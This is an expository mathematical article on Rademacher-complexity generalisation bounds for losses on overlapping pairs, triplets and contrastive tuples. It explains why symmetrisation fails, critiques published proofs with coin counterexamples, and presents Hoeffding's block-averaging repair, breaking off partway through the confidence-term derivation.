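# Rademacher bounds for overlapping training tuples: why symmetrisation fails and what replaces it

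## Overlapping tuples, generalisation gaps and Rademacher complexity

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a set of functions can fit random noise, is a standard tool for proving such bounds. The textbook version assumes that the training examples are independent. Many models break this assumption by design because they learn from pairs, triplets or larger groups built from one collection of data points, with the same point appearing in many groups. Document ranking, face recognition and contrastive representation learning all work this way. Generalisation bounds still exist in these settings, but they require a different proof and a different way of counting the sample size.

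### Risk, function class and gap

The ordinary setting has one loss per data point. Points $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all follow the same distribution and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. A loss is a number measuring how badly a model does on a point, for instance the squared difference between a predicted and an observed value. Each model $h$ therefore gives a function $f(z)=\ell(h,z)$ from points to losses. The function class $\mathcal F$ contains one such function for every model that training could return. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, give the usual definitions of the two risks:

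$$L(f)=\mathbb E[f(Z)],\qquad \hat L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(Z_i).$$

The population risk $L(f)$ of a model $f$ is its expected loss on fresh data, and the empirical risk $\hat L_n(f)$ is its average loss on the training data. The generalisation gap is $L(f)-\hat L_n(f)$, which is positive when the model does better on the training data than it is expected to do on fresh data.

The gap is easy to control for a single function fixed in advance, because $\hat L_n(f)$ is then an average of $n$ independent terms with mean $L(f)$. But training chooses the function using the data. Suppose 1,000 models each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each model has a population risk of one half and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one model does so is about 62 per cent. If one does, a procedure that keeps the best performer will return a model with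 an empirical risk of zero and a gap of one half.

The remedy is to bound the largest gap in the class, $\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,(L(f)-\hat L_n(f))$, so that the guarantee covers whichever function is chosen using the data. Kandasamy's lecture slides, *Statistical Learning Theory*, contrast this uniform guarantee with the much weaker pointwise one, which holds with high probability for each function separately. If no gap in the class exceeds $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the function with the lowest empirical risk has a population risk within $2\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

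### Rademacher complexity

For a finite class one can add up the failure probabilities of the individual functions, and the logarithm of their number enters the bound. A neural network with real-valued weights gives an infinite class, so something other than counting has to measure its size. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be Rademacher signs: independent random variables, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$ is

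$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(Z_i)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the signs. In words: draw a sample, attach a random sign to each point, find the function whose values line up best with the signs, and average the result over many repetitions. A class with a single function has complexity 0, since the signs cancel on average. If the functions take the values $\pm1$ and the class can match every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1. *Rademacher Complexity*, a slide deck from Brown University, gives these as the two ends of the scale.

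Two opposite functions, $g$ and $-g$, already show how the quantity behaves. Whichever way the signed sum comes out, one of the two functions makes it positive, so the supremum is an absolute value:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\{g,-g\})=\mathbb E\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i g(Z_i)\right|.$$

Let the points be fair coin values, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $g(z)=z$. Each product $\sigma_iZ_i$ is again a fair sign, and the sum is the position of a random walk after $n$ steps. With four coins, the walk ends at distance 4 from the origin in two of the 16 cases, distance 2 in eight and distance 0 in six. The mean distance is 1.5, so the complexity is $1.5/4=0.375$. The complexity falls to 0.080 with 100 coins and 0.0080 with 10,000. For large $n$ it is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or about $0.80/\sqrt n$.

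That rate, $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples, is the usual one. Massart's lemma gives it for every finite class. If the functions take values in $[-B,B]$, then $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)\le B\sqrt{2\log|\mathcal F|/n}$, which is $1.18/\sqrt n$ for the two coin functions. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) derives bounds for decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines, all of which fall at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. The complexity of very rich classes can fall more slowly. Halving the complexity term normally takes four times as many examples, so it matters a lot what counts as an example.

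### The standard bound

Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be i.i.d. and let every function in $\mathcal F$ take values in $[0,1]$. Then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$L(f)\;\le\;\hat L_n(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is the form given in *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of the textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar. The term $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)$ bounds the expected largest gap, and the last term, the confidence term, allows for an unlucky sample. If the losses lie in an interval of length $B$ instead of 1, the confidence term is multiplied by $B$. The chapter also gives a version that replaces $\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)$ with its value on the observed sample, which averages over the signs only. The confidence term then becomes $3\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

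For the two coin functions with $n=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, the interval has length 2 and the bound on the gap is $0.159+0.245=0.404$. The largest gap here is the absolute value of the average coin, which is at most 0.20 with probability 96 per cent. So the bound is correct and about twice as large as it needs to be, which is modest slack for a theorem that assumes nothing about the distribution.

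Definitions of Rademacher complexity differ by a factor of two between papers, which matters when comparing bounds. Bartlett and Mendelson take the absolute value of the sum and use $2/n$ where the formula above has $1/n$, so their main risk bound has no 2 in front of the complexity. Sonoda and colleagues keep $1/n$ but also take the absolute value, which lets them bound gaps in both directions at once. For functions with $|f|\le b$, their confidence term is $b\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/n}$. They checked the whole argument by computer in the proof language Lean. All these versions require independent examples, and the proof uses independence at a specific step.

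### Pairs, triplets and contrastive tuples

In many tasks, the loss can only be computed on a group of $t$ points, called a tuple, so it is a function $f(z_1,\dots,z_t)$.

Ranking is the simplest case, with $t=2$. *Learning from Networked Examples* (Wang, Guo and Ramon, 2014) describes pairwise document ranking, where each training example is a pair of documents and the target is which one should rank higher. The pairs come from a collection of documents, and each document can appear in many pairs.

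Metric learning trains a measure of distance between items such as photographs of faces. It commonly uses triplets, in which two points belong to the same class and the third to a different one. The loss is low when the two matching points lie closer together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability and Generalization of Triplet Learning*, define the empirical risk as an average over all $n_+(n_+-1)n_-$ triplets that $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative points can form. Fifty of each give 122,500 triplets, but a set in which no two triplets share a point can contain at most 25, because each triplet uses two positives. Practitioners often train on only a subset of the possible triplets, as *Sparse Compositional Metric Learning* (2014) notes.

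Contrastive learning extends the triplet to $k$ negatives. A tuple contains an anchor $x$, a positive $x^+$ that should lie near it, and negatives $x^-_1,\dots,x^-_k$ that should lie far away, so $t=k+2$. The model is a function $r$ that turns each point into a vector. One common loss, which Hieu and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, use as their example, is

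$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i=1}^k e^{-v_i}\Bigr),\qquad v_i=r(x)^\top r(x^+)-r(x)^\top r(x^-_i).$$

The loss is small when the anchor's vector is much more similar to the positive's than to any negative's. Earlier analyses assumed independent tuples, but Hieu and Ledent point out that in practice the labelled data form a fixed pool and reusing points across tuples is standard.

The population risk is still the expected loss on a fresh tuple, and the empirical risk is the average loss over the training tuples. If the points are i.i.d. and the choice of tuples does not depend on the points' values, each training tuple has the same marginal distribution as a fresh one, so the empirical risk of a fixed function is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. Overlap changes how far this estimate deviates from the population risk.

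### How overlap arises

Four points, numbered 1 to 4, form six pairs: 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. Each point is in three pairs, so replacing point 1 changes half of the losses. The pair 12 shares a point with every other pair except 34. If each point is a coin flip, the six pairs have 16 possible joint outcomes, because four flips determine all six pairs. Six independent pairs would need twelve flips and have 4,096 possible joint outcomes.

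The number of different groups of $t$ that can be formed from $N$ points is $\binom Nt$, which grows like $N^t/t!$, but the number that can be chosen so that no two share a point grows only like $N/t$.

| Points | All pairs | Disjoint pairs | All groups of three | Disjoint groups of three |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 50 | 161,700 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 | 166,167,000 | 333 |
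| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 5,000 | 166,616,670,000 | 3,333 |

Class labels rule out some groups, but the count is still very large. For a class with $N_c$ points, Hieu and Ledent count $2\binom{N_c}{2}\binom{N-N_c}{k}$ contrastive tuples whose anchor and positive come from that class. Ten classes of 100 points each, with four negatives per tuple, give about $2.7\times10^{15}$ tuples, of which at most 166 can be disjoint.

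The following notation keeps the different counts apart.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | number of data points |
| $t$ | number of points in a tuple |
| $M$ | number of tuples used in training, whether all possible ones or a selection |
| $q=\lfloor N/t\rfloor$ | largest number of tuples of which no two share a point, before any restriction by class |
| $k$ | number of negatives in a contrastive tuple, so that $t=k+2$ |
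| $C$ | number of classes |

The letter $n$ still means a number of independent examples, as in the standard bound. Papers differ in what their sample size counts. Hieu and Ledent (2026), in *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning*, warn that $N$ counts tuples in the work on independent tuples but labelled points in their own. Since $N$ points yield only about $N/k$ disjoint tuples, a requirement that looks $k$ times larger in their paper can be the same requirement in different units.

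### Effective sample size

Overlapping tuples carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The effective sample size measures this loss by giving the number of independent examples that would provide the same guarantee as the dependent ones. Wang and colleagues define it relative to a particular statistical task, so its value can depend on the task.

In the four-coin example, when the function on a pair is the average, $(x+x')/2$, averaging it over all six pairs gives the mean of the four coins, which has variance $1/4$. The function's value on one pair has variance $1/2$, so its average over two independent pairs also has variance $1/4$. For this function, the six pairs therefore have an effective sample size of 2. With 100 coins, the same calculation gives the 4,950 pairs an effective sample size of 50. In both cases the effective sample size equals $q$.

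Now let the function be the product $xx'$. The products for pairs 12 and 13 are uncorrelated even though both contain coin 1, and the same is true of any other two pairs. The average over the six pairs therefore has variance $1/6$, the same as for six independent pairs. But a uniform bound has to cover the least favourable function in the class, so if the class contains averages as well as products, the bound cannot count the six pairs as six independent ones.

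Bounds for dependent examples often keep the form of the standard bound but replace $n$ with an effective sample size. For example, *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) presents a confidence term that divides the number of training examples by a factor that varies with the dependencies among them. The factor is 1 when the examples are independent.

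## Checking the standard proof: the step that needs independent tuples

The standard bound has a complexity term, which comes from symmetrisation (the argument with random signs), and a confidence term, which comes from a concentration inequality. Both arguments use independence and can fail if one treats $M$ overlapping tuples as $M$ independent examples. Most of the individual steps still hold when tuples overlap, however, so it helps to take them in order.

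Let $T_1,\dots,T_M$ be the training tuples and $T'_1,\dots,T'_M$ their ghosts, which are imaginary tuples that exist only inside the proof. Let $\mathrm{Rad}_M(\mathcal F)$ be the complexity with one sign on each tuple. Symmetrisation is then a chain of three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E\sup_{f}\Bigl(L(f)-\frac1M\sum_{j}f(T_j)\Bigr)
&\le \mathbb E\sup_{f}\frac1M\sum_{j}\bigl(f(T'_j)-f(T_j)\bigr) &&\text{(ghost sample)}\\
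&= \mathbb E\sup_{f}\frac1M\sum_{j}\sigma_j\bigl(f(T'_j)-f(T_j)\bigr) &&\text{(swap and signs)}\\
&\le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_M(\mathcal F) &&\text{(split)}
\end{aligned}$$

Every line of the proof is correct when the tuples are independent. If they overlap, the ghost step and the split still hold, but the equality that comes between them does not hold in general.

### The ghost sample

The proof has to compare the population risk, which is an expectation, with an average over training tuples, so it uses a ghost sample to replace the expectation with a second average. The ghost sample consists of $N$ new points drawn from the same distribution and grouped in the same pattern as the real ones, so if a training pair consists of points 2 and 9, its ghost consists of new points 2 and 9. The average loss on the ghost tuples has expectation $L(f)$, because each ghost tuple has the distribution of a fresh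 tuple and linearity of expectation does not require independence.

Jensen's inequality then moves the expectation over the ghost sample outside the supremum. Choosing the best function separately for each ghost sample gives an average at least as large as choosing one function for all of them. This step requires the ghost sample to be independent of the training sample but puts no condition on how the training tuples relate to one another, so it still holds when they overlap.

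The coin example uses 100 fair coins with values $+1$ or $-1$, all 4,950 pairs, and the two functions $(x+x')/2$ and $-(x+x')/2$. Both functions have a population risk of zero. The average of $(x+x')/2$ over all pairs equals the average of the coins, so the largest gap is the absolute value of that average, which has expectation 0.080. The ghost step replaces this expectation with the expected distance between two independent averages of 100 coins, which is 0.113. The step is valid but makes the bound somewhat looser.

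### Why independent examples can change places

Suppose the examples are independent. Example 1 and its ghost have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the joint distribution of the pair unchanged. The swap doesn't affect the other examples either, because none of them depends on example 1. The same is true of every other pair, so the joint distribution of the $2n$ real and ghost examples is the same after any of the $2^n$ possible patterns of swaps.

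Swapping example $i$ with its ghost flips the sign of $f(Z'_i)-f(Z_i)$ and leaves the other differences unchanged. Giving each difference a random sign is therefore equivalent to swapping a random subset of the examples with their ghosts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the signs as coin flips that decide which of $Z_i$ and $Z'_i$ belongs to the real sample and which to the ghost sample.

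Let $D_i(f)=f(Z'_i)-f(Z_i)$. The equality requires $(D_1,\dots,D_n)$ and $(\sigma_1D_1,\dots,\sigma_nD_n)$ to have the same joint distribution, simultaneously for all functions in the class. It isn't enough for each $D_i$ to be symmetric around zero by itself.

The examples need not be identically distributed, because the swap exchanges each one only with its own ghost. Hieu and Ledent's 2026 paper states the Rademacher bound in this more general form, although Sonoda and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption "essential" for symmetrisation and note that their concentration inequality needs only independence. Independence is harder to drop. In the Lean proof by Sonoda and colleagues, the sample is by construction a product of $n$ separate draws, so the theorem has no independence hypothesis for a user to check. A list of overlapping pairs is not such a product, so the theorem does not cover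 it.

### What happens when one pair changes places

Three coins form the pairs 12, 13 and 23. If all three real coins show $+1$ and all three ghost coins show $-1$, the function $(x+x')/2$ equals 1 on every real pair and $-1$ on every ghost pair. Exchanging only pair 12 with its ghost changes the values in the real positions to $-1$, 1 and 1. No three coins can produce this list, because the value on pair 12 requires coin 1 to show $-1$ and the value on pair 13 requires it to show $+1$. The exchange produces this list with probability 1/32, so it changes the joint distribution.

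The exchange changes the joint distribution of the values on pairs 12 and 13, as their covariance shows. Before the exchange, the values are $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $(x_1+x_3)/2$, which share the term $x_1/2$, so their covariance is $1/4$. After the exchange, they are $(x'_1+x'_2)/2$ and $(x_1+x_3)/2$, which have no coin in common, so their covariance is 0.

With 100 coins, this removes almost all of the variation that the proof is supposed to bound. Each difference $f(T'_j)-f(T_j)$ has variance 1 and a covariance of $1/2$ with each of the 196 other differences whose pairs share a coin with its own. It therefore contributes $1+196\times\tfrac12=99$ to the variance of the sum. Independent signs make the covariance terms average to zero, which leaves only the variance of 1. The signed average has an expected absolute value of 0.011, compared with 0.113 for the line above it in the chain, so it is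 too small by a factor of about $\sqrt{99}$, or roughly ten.

Two other exchanges do preserve the joint distribution. One can exchange a single point with its ghost, because the points are independent. But this changes every tuple that contains the point, 99 pairs out of 4,950 in the coin example. It also mixes real and ghost points inside a pair. If only point 1 changes places, the difference

$$f(z'_1,z'_2)-f(z_1,z_2)\quad\text{becomes}\quad f(z_1,z'_2)-f(z'_1,z_2),$$

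which in general is neither the old difference nor its negative. No single sign can stand for the exchange. *On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions* (2013) reports this difficulty for algorithms that receive points one at a time and compare each new point with earlier ones. The coupling between the two members of a pair makes the ordinary swap produce complicated terms instead of Rademacher averages. Attaching signs to points can be made to work, but it takes a different argument.

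We can also exchange the entire real sample with the entire ghost sample, but this multiplies every difference by the same sign, which produces no cancellation.

### The failed swap in a published proof

London, Huang and Getoor (2013), in *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations*, studied exactly this setting: independent points, and a training set of $m$ pairs that may share them. They recognised that the pairs are dependent but wrote that this does not affect the traditional symmetry argument. Their proof exchanges one pair $Z_i$ with its ghost $Z'_i$ and states that

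$$\mathbb P(Z_1,\dots,Z'_i,\dots,Z_m)=\mathbb P(Z'_1,\dots,Z_i,\dots,Z'_m).$$

The equation is true because each side has a mixed list, with one pair from one sample and the rest from the other, and swapping the two entire samples turns one list into the other. But the proof requires the mixed list to have the same distribution as the unmixed list $(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)$, and the three-coin example shows that it may not.

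Their theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1, so the coin functions must be rescaled to $\tfrac12\pm(x+x')/4$. The expected largest gap is then 0.040, but the complexity term that is supposed to bound it is only 0.019. The theorem's final bound still holds in this example because its confidence term is 0.174 at the 95 per cent level. London and colleagues derive that term by a method that allows for overlap.

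That slack disappears with a richer class. Let each point be a list of 100 million independent coin flips, and let the class contain the same two functions for every position in the list. The confidence term does not grow with the class, and the complexity term, computed with 4,950 signs, grows too slowly to cover the largest gap. The 95 per cent bound is below 0.26, but the largest gap reaches 0.26 in almost every sample. So the theorem itself is false as a uniform bound.

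London and colleagues present their complexity term, $O(1/\sqrt m)$, as a slight improvement on the one in earlier work by Usunier and colleagues, but the improvement comes from the invalid step. The earlier term is of order $\sqrt{\rho/m}$, where $\rho$ is the largest number of training pairs that contain the same point.

### The split, and the size of the error

The last step of the chain separates the ghost terms from the real ones and does not require independent tuples. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and $-\sigma_j$ has the same distribution as $\sigma_j$, so the bound splits into one Rademacher complexity for the ghost tuples and one for the real tuples. The two are equal if the ghost tuples have the same overlap pattern as the real ones.

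The usual methods for calculating a complexity also remain valid. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes the symmetrisation inequality, which compares expectations over the sample, from results that hold for every fixed sample: Massart's lemma, the contraction lemma (which passes from the complexity of the losses to that of the models) and Dudley's entropy integral (which uses the number of functions needed to approximate the class). These results use the sample only as a list of values, so it doesn't matter how the sample was drawn. The error is easy to miss because the calculation still gives a small, correct value for $\mathrm{Rad}_M(\mathcal F)$, but that value no longer bounds the gap.

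The table gives the value at each stage for three samples. A valid step never lowers this value. The last column shows a more extreme case of overlap.

| Stage | 100 independent coins | All 4,950 pairs of 100 coins | One toss copied 100 times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected largest gap | 0.080 | 0.080 | 1 |
| After the ghost sample | 0.113 | 0.113 | 1 |
| After the swap and signs | 0.113 | 0.011 | 0.080 |
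| After the split (twice the complexity) | 0.159 | 0.016 | 0.159 |

Someone who applied the standard bound to the pairs with $n=4{,}950$ would add a confidence term of 0.035 to the 0.016 and conclude that the largest gap stays below about 0.051 with probability at least 95 per cent. The average of the 100 coins can only be a multiple of 0.02, so the bound fails whenever that average is at least 0.06 in absolute value, which happens with probability 0.62.

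### One toss copied 100 times

The third column of the table describes a valid set of overlapping pairs. Number 101 independent coins from 0 to 100 and train on the 100 pairs that join coin 0 to each other coin. Let the two functions be $f(x,x')=x$ and $f(x,x')=-x$, where $x$ is the value of coin 0 in every training pair. Each pair has the distribution of a fresh pair, but all 100 training values are copies of one toss. Both functions have a population risk of zero, but in every sample one of them has an empirical risk of $-1$, so the largest gap is always 1.

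Twice the complexity with 100 signs is only 0.159, because the signs cancel even though the values do not. The full 95 per cent bound is 0.404, the same as for 100 independent coins, and it fails every time. Wang and colleagues note more generally that without any independence assumption, examples may correlate perfectly, which makes learning impossible. They regard an effective sample size of 1 as reasonable when all the examples share one point.

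The copied toss also contradicts a broader claim. In *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, Lauer (2023) sets out to show that several standard bounds, including a Rademacher bound, hold for dependent data without any penalty for the dependence. If this were true, one could improve a guarantee by duplicating the data. The framework covers arbitrary dependent sequences, including one toss repeated 100 times. For that sequence, the largest gap is always 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which exceeds the 95 per cent Rademacher bound of 0.20.

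Lauer uses a different ghost sample, in which every ghost example is an independent draw from the distribution of its real counterpart, and this works for the ghost step. For the swap, Lauer relies on each difference between a real loss and its ghost being symmetric around zero, which is true for the copied toss. But if the real coin shows $+1$, every difference $z'_i-z$ is 0 or $-2$, and if it shows $-1$, every difference is 0 or 2, so the nonzero differences always have the same sign. Multiplying them by independent random signs lets them cancel each other, which the original differences never do.

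McDonald and Shalizi (2011) had already warned in *Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* that an independent copy of a time series does not provide the symmetry the proof needs.

### Concentration: count points instead of tuples

The confidence term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which Zhang and Amini state as follows. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent, and let $g$ be a function whose value changes by at most $c_i$ when $X_i$ alone changes. Then for every $\varepsilon>0$,

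$$\Pr\bigl(g(X_1,\dots,X_n)-\mathbb E\,g(X_1,\dots,X_n)\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right).$$

In the standard proof, $g$ is the largest gap. If losses lie in an interval of length $B$, changing one of $n$ examples moves each empirical risk, and therefore the largest gap, by at most $B/n$. Lecture slides from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) give the same step for classification errors, where $B=1$. Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $B\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$.

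The $M$ tuples cannot serve as the variables $X_i$, with $c_i=B/M$, because overlapping tuples are not independent. This error is separate from the failed swap and matters even with the exact expected largest gap, which is 0.080 in the coin example. Adding the incorrect confidence term of 0.035 gives 0.115, which the gap should exceed in at most 5 per cent of samples, but it does so in 27 per cent. Lauer's paper contains a version of McDiarmid's inequality for arbitrary dependent sequences, which the copied toss shows is also false. For 100 copies of one toss with values 0 and 1, the inequality would put the probability that the average exceeds its mean by more than 0.4 below $10^{-13}$, when the true probability is one half.

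The repair is simple. The largest gap is a function of the points as well as of the tuples, and the points are independent. So one applies McDiarmid's inequality to the $N$ points and counts how many losses each of them can change. When training uses all tuples, each point belongs to a share $t/N$ of them:

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{t-1}}{\binom Nt}=\frac tN.$$

Replacing one point therefore changes the largest gap by at most $tB/N$. The sum of the squares is $N(tB/N)^2=t^2B^2/N$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest gap exceeds its expectation by no more than

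$$tB\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This corresponds to $N/t^2$ independent examples, fewer than the $N/t$ disjoint tuples that the points can form. Averaging over blocks of disjoint tuples recovers the lost factor of $t$ and makes the symmetrisation step valid.

For the coins, the formula gives 0.49 at the 95 per cent level. The bound can be tightened for these particular functions, because replacing a coin changes $(x+x')/2$ by at most 1, which is half the length of the interval from $-1$ to 1. Each coin can then change the largest gap by at most 0.02, and the confidence term falls to 0.245, seven times the incorrect value of 0.035.

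The same count works for an incomplete set of tuples, as long as the choice of tuples does not depend on the values of the points. If point $i$ belongs to $m_i$ of the $M$ training tuples, then $c_i=m_iB/M$. London and colleagues use this count in another theorem of the same paper, where they apply McDiarmid's inequality correctly. In the copied toss example, coin 0 belongs to every training pair, so $c_0=B$. The confidence term then exceeds $B$ and the bound is vacuous, as it should be for that sample.

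Bounds that use the complexity of the observed sample need a second application of McDiarmid's inequality, this time to the complexity itself. Here too, changes have to be counted per observation. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) does this for losses on pairs in a causal inference problem. It pairs up $m$ observations at random, so that no two pairs share an observation, puts one sign on each of the $k=\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ pairs, and averages the complexity over all such pairings. For losses of absolute value at most $b$, replacing one observation changes the complexity of a given pairing by at most $2b/k$. Since the observation belongs to one of the pairs with probability $2k/m$, the averaged complexity changes by at most $4b/m$.

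### A checklist for published bounds

Three questions usually settle whether a bound covers overlapping tuples.

1. What did the authors draw independently? A theorem for independent tuples can be entirely correct and still not apply to tuples built from one pool. The earlier contrastive analyses that Hieu and Ledent set out to replace are of this kind.
2. What does the sample size count? If only the points are independent, a complexity or confidence term that shrinks with the number of tuples alone needs an explanation. The two terms can use different counts, so each needs its own check.
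3. Where do the signs sit? One independent sign per tuple is safe if the tuples carrying the signs are disjoint. If they overlap, look for the line that introduces the signs and ask which exchange of real and ghost data would justify it.

The answers for the works discussed above are as follows.

| Work | Independent draws | Count in the complexity term | One sign for each | Symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
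| Earlier contrastive analyses, as described by Hieu and Ledent | tuples | tuples | tuple | valid |
| London and colleagues | points | training pairs | training pair | invalid when pairs overlap |
| Lauer | none required | terms of the sequence | term | invalid in general |
| *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* | points | disjoint pairs | disjoint pair | valid |

The coin example gives a quick numerical test of a proposed bound for all pairs. If the bound on the expected largest gap comes out below 0.080 for 100 points, 4,950 pairs and the two coin functions, it is wrong. A larger value does not prove the bound right, since a wrong bound can be loose enough to exceed 0.080 in this example.

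## Using every tuple from one sample: averaging over disjoint blocks

Suppose the $N$ points are i.i.d. and the empirical risk averages the loss over every tuple they can form. This is the most regular kind of overlap, since every point belongs to the same number of tuples. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding used the oldest remedy for it to bound the error of a single average. He rewrote the average over overlapping tuples as an average of many smaller averages, each over tuples that share no points. The standard proof works for each smaller average, and convexity extends the result to the full average.

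### U-statistics

A U-statistic is the average of a function over all tuples of a given size:

$$U_N(f)=\frac{(N-t)!}{N!}\sum_{(i_1,\dots,i_t)}f(Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_t}),$$

where the sum runs over all ordered lists of $t$ different indices. If the order of the points makes no difference to $f$, this equals the average over the $\binom Nt$ unordered groups. Order does matter for a contrastive loss, which treats the anchor differently from the negatives. It also matters in *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings*, where part of the loss combines the treatment from one observation with the covariates of another.

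The U stands for unbiased. Any $t$ different points are independent draws, so every term of the sum has expectation $L(f)$, and so does the average. This requires the indices to differ. With 100 fair coins and the product $xx'$, the population risk is 0, but a coin paired with itself always gives 1, so an average over all 10,000 ordered pairs, including the 100 self-pairs, would have expectation 0.01.

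For example, the sample variance with $N-1$ in the denominator is the U-statistic of $(x-x')^2/2$. Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, cites a 1946 result by Halmos that no estimator that is unbiased for every distribution has a smaller variance than the U-statistic. Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, therefore describe the dependence between tuples as a drawback accepted in return for a low-variance estimate.

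### Hoeffding's block representation

Put the points in some order $\pi$ and cut the list into consecutive groups of $t$, ignoring any points left over at the end. This gives a block of $q=\lfloor N/t\rfloor$ disjoint tuples, with average loss

$$V_\pi(f)=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^q f\bigl(Z_{\pi((j-1)t+1)},\dots,Z_{\pi(jt)}\bigr).$$

Hoeffding's representation states that the U-statistic is the average of these block averages over all $N!$ orderings:

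$$U_N(f)=\frac1{N!}\sum_\pi V_\pi(f).$$

Four points are enough to check this by hand. Assume that $f$ ignores order and write $f_{12}$ for its value on points 1 and 2. The 24 orderings produce only three different pairings, and each pairing comes from eight orderings, because one can exchange the two pairs and reverse either of them. The right-hand side is therefore

$$\frac13\left(\frac{f_{12}+f_{34}}2+\frac{f_{13}+f_{24}}2+\frac{f_{14}+f_{23}}2\right)=\frac{f_{12}+f_{13}+f_{14}+f_{23}+f_{24}+f_{34}}6,$$

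which is the average over all six pairs.

The general proof counts orderings. For any ordered tuple and any of the $q$ positions in the block, exactly $(N-t)!$ orderings put that tuple in that position, since the other points can go anywhere. Every tuple therefore appears equally often and receives equal weight. *Escaping the Curse of Dimensionality in Similarity Learning* (2018) gives this count for triplets. With six points, each of the 120 ordered triplets appears in 12 of the 720 orderings, with weight $1/2$ each time, so its total weight in the average is $1/120$.

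Averaging over all the pairings uses every point, even when each pairing leaves some out. For example, there are 15 ways to choose two disjoint pairs from five points, each leaving one point out, and each of the ten possible pairs appears in three of them.

The representation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any list of values, independent or not. It requires all the tuples, with equal weights. If training uses an arbitrary subset, the tuples may not divide evenly into blocks of $q$.

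### From all tuples to one block

The proof starts by inserting the representation into the largest gap. Because $L(f)$ does not depend on the ordering, it can go inside the average:

$$\sup_f\bigl(L(f)-U_N(f)\bigr)=\sup_f\frac1{N!}\sum_\pi\bigl(L(f)-V_\pi(f)\bigr)\le\frac1{N!}\sum_\pi\sup_f\bigl(L(f)-V_\pi(f)\bigr).$$

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, since a supremum of linear functions is convex. The right side is at least as large because the worst function can differ from one ordering to the next, while the left side uses a single function for all of them.

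For instance, let four coins show $+1,+1,-1,-1$, and let the class contain $xx'$ and $-xx'$. The average product is $1$ for the pairing 12, 34 and $-1$ for the other two pairings. The average over all six pairs is $-1/3$, so the largest gap is $1/3$. Each pairing has a largest gap of $1$, so the right-hand side is $1$.

Now take expectations. The points are i.i.d., so reordering them does not change their joint distribution, and all $N!$ terms on the right have the same expectation. It is enough to keep the block that takes the points in their original order. Write $V$ for its average loss and $T_1,\dots,T_q$ for its tuples. These tuples share no points and are therefore independent, so exchanging one of them with its ghost preserves the joint distribution. The whole symmetrisation chain now goes through:

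$$\mathbb E\sup_f\bigl(L(f)-U_N(f)\bigr)\le\mathbb E\sup_f\bigl(L(f)-V(f)\bigr)\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_q(\mathcal F).$$

Different blocks reuse the same points, so they depend strongly on each other. This dependence does not affect the argument, because Jensen's inequality does not require independence and we apply random signs only to the $q$ tuples within a single block.

### The confidence term

The same argument gives a confidence term evaluated at $q$. Let $G$ be the largest gap computed from all tuples and $G_q$ the largest gap computed from one block. The function $e^{\lambda x}$ is increasing and convex for $\lambda>0$, so applying Jensen's inequality again gives $\mathbb E e^{\lambda G}\le\mathbb E e^{\lambda G_q}$.

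If losses lie in an interval of length $B$, replacing one tuple of the block changes $G_q$ by at most $B/q$. The $q$ tuples are independent, so the exponential bound behind McDiarmid's inequality applies to them:

$$\mathbb E e^{\lambda G_q}\le\exp\left(\lambda\,\mathbb E G_q+\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{8q}\right).$$

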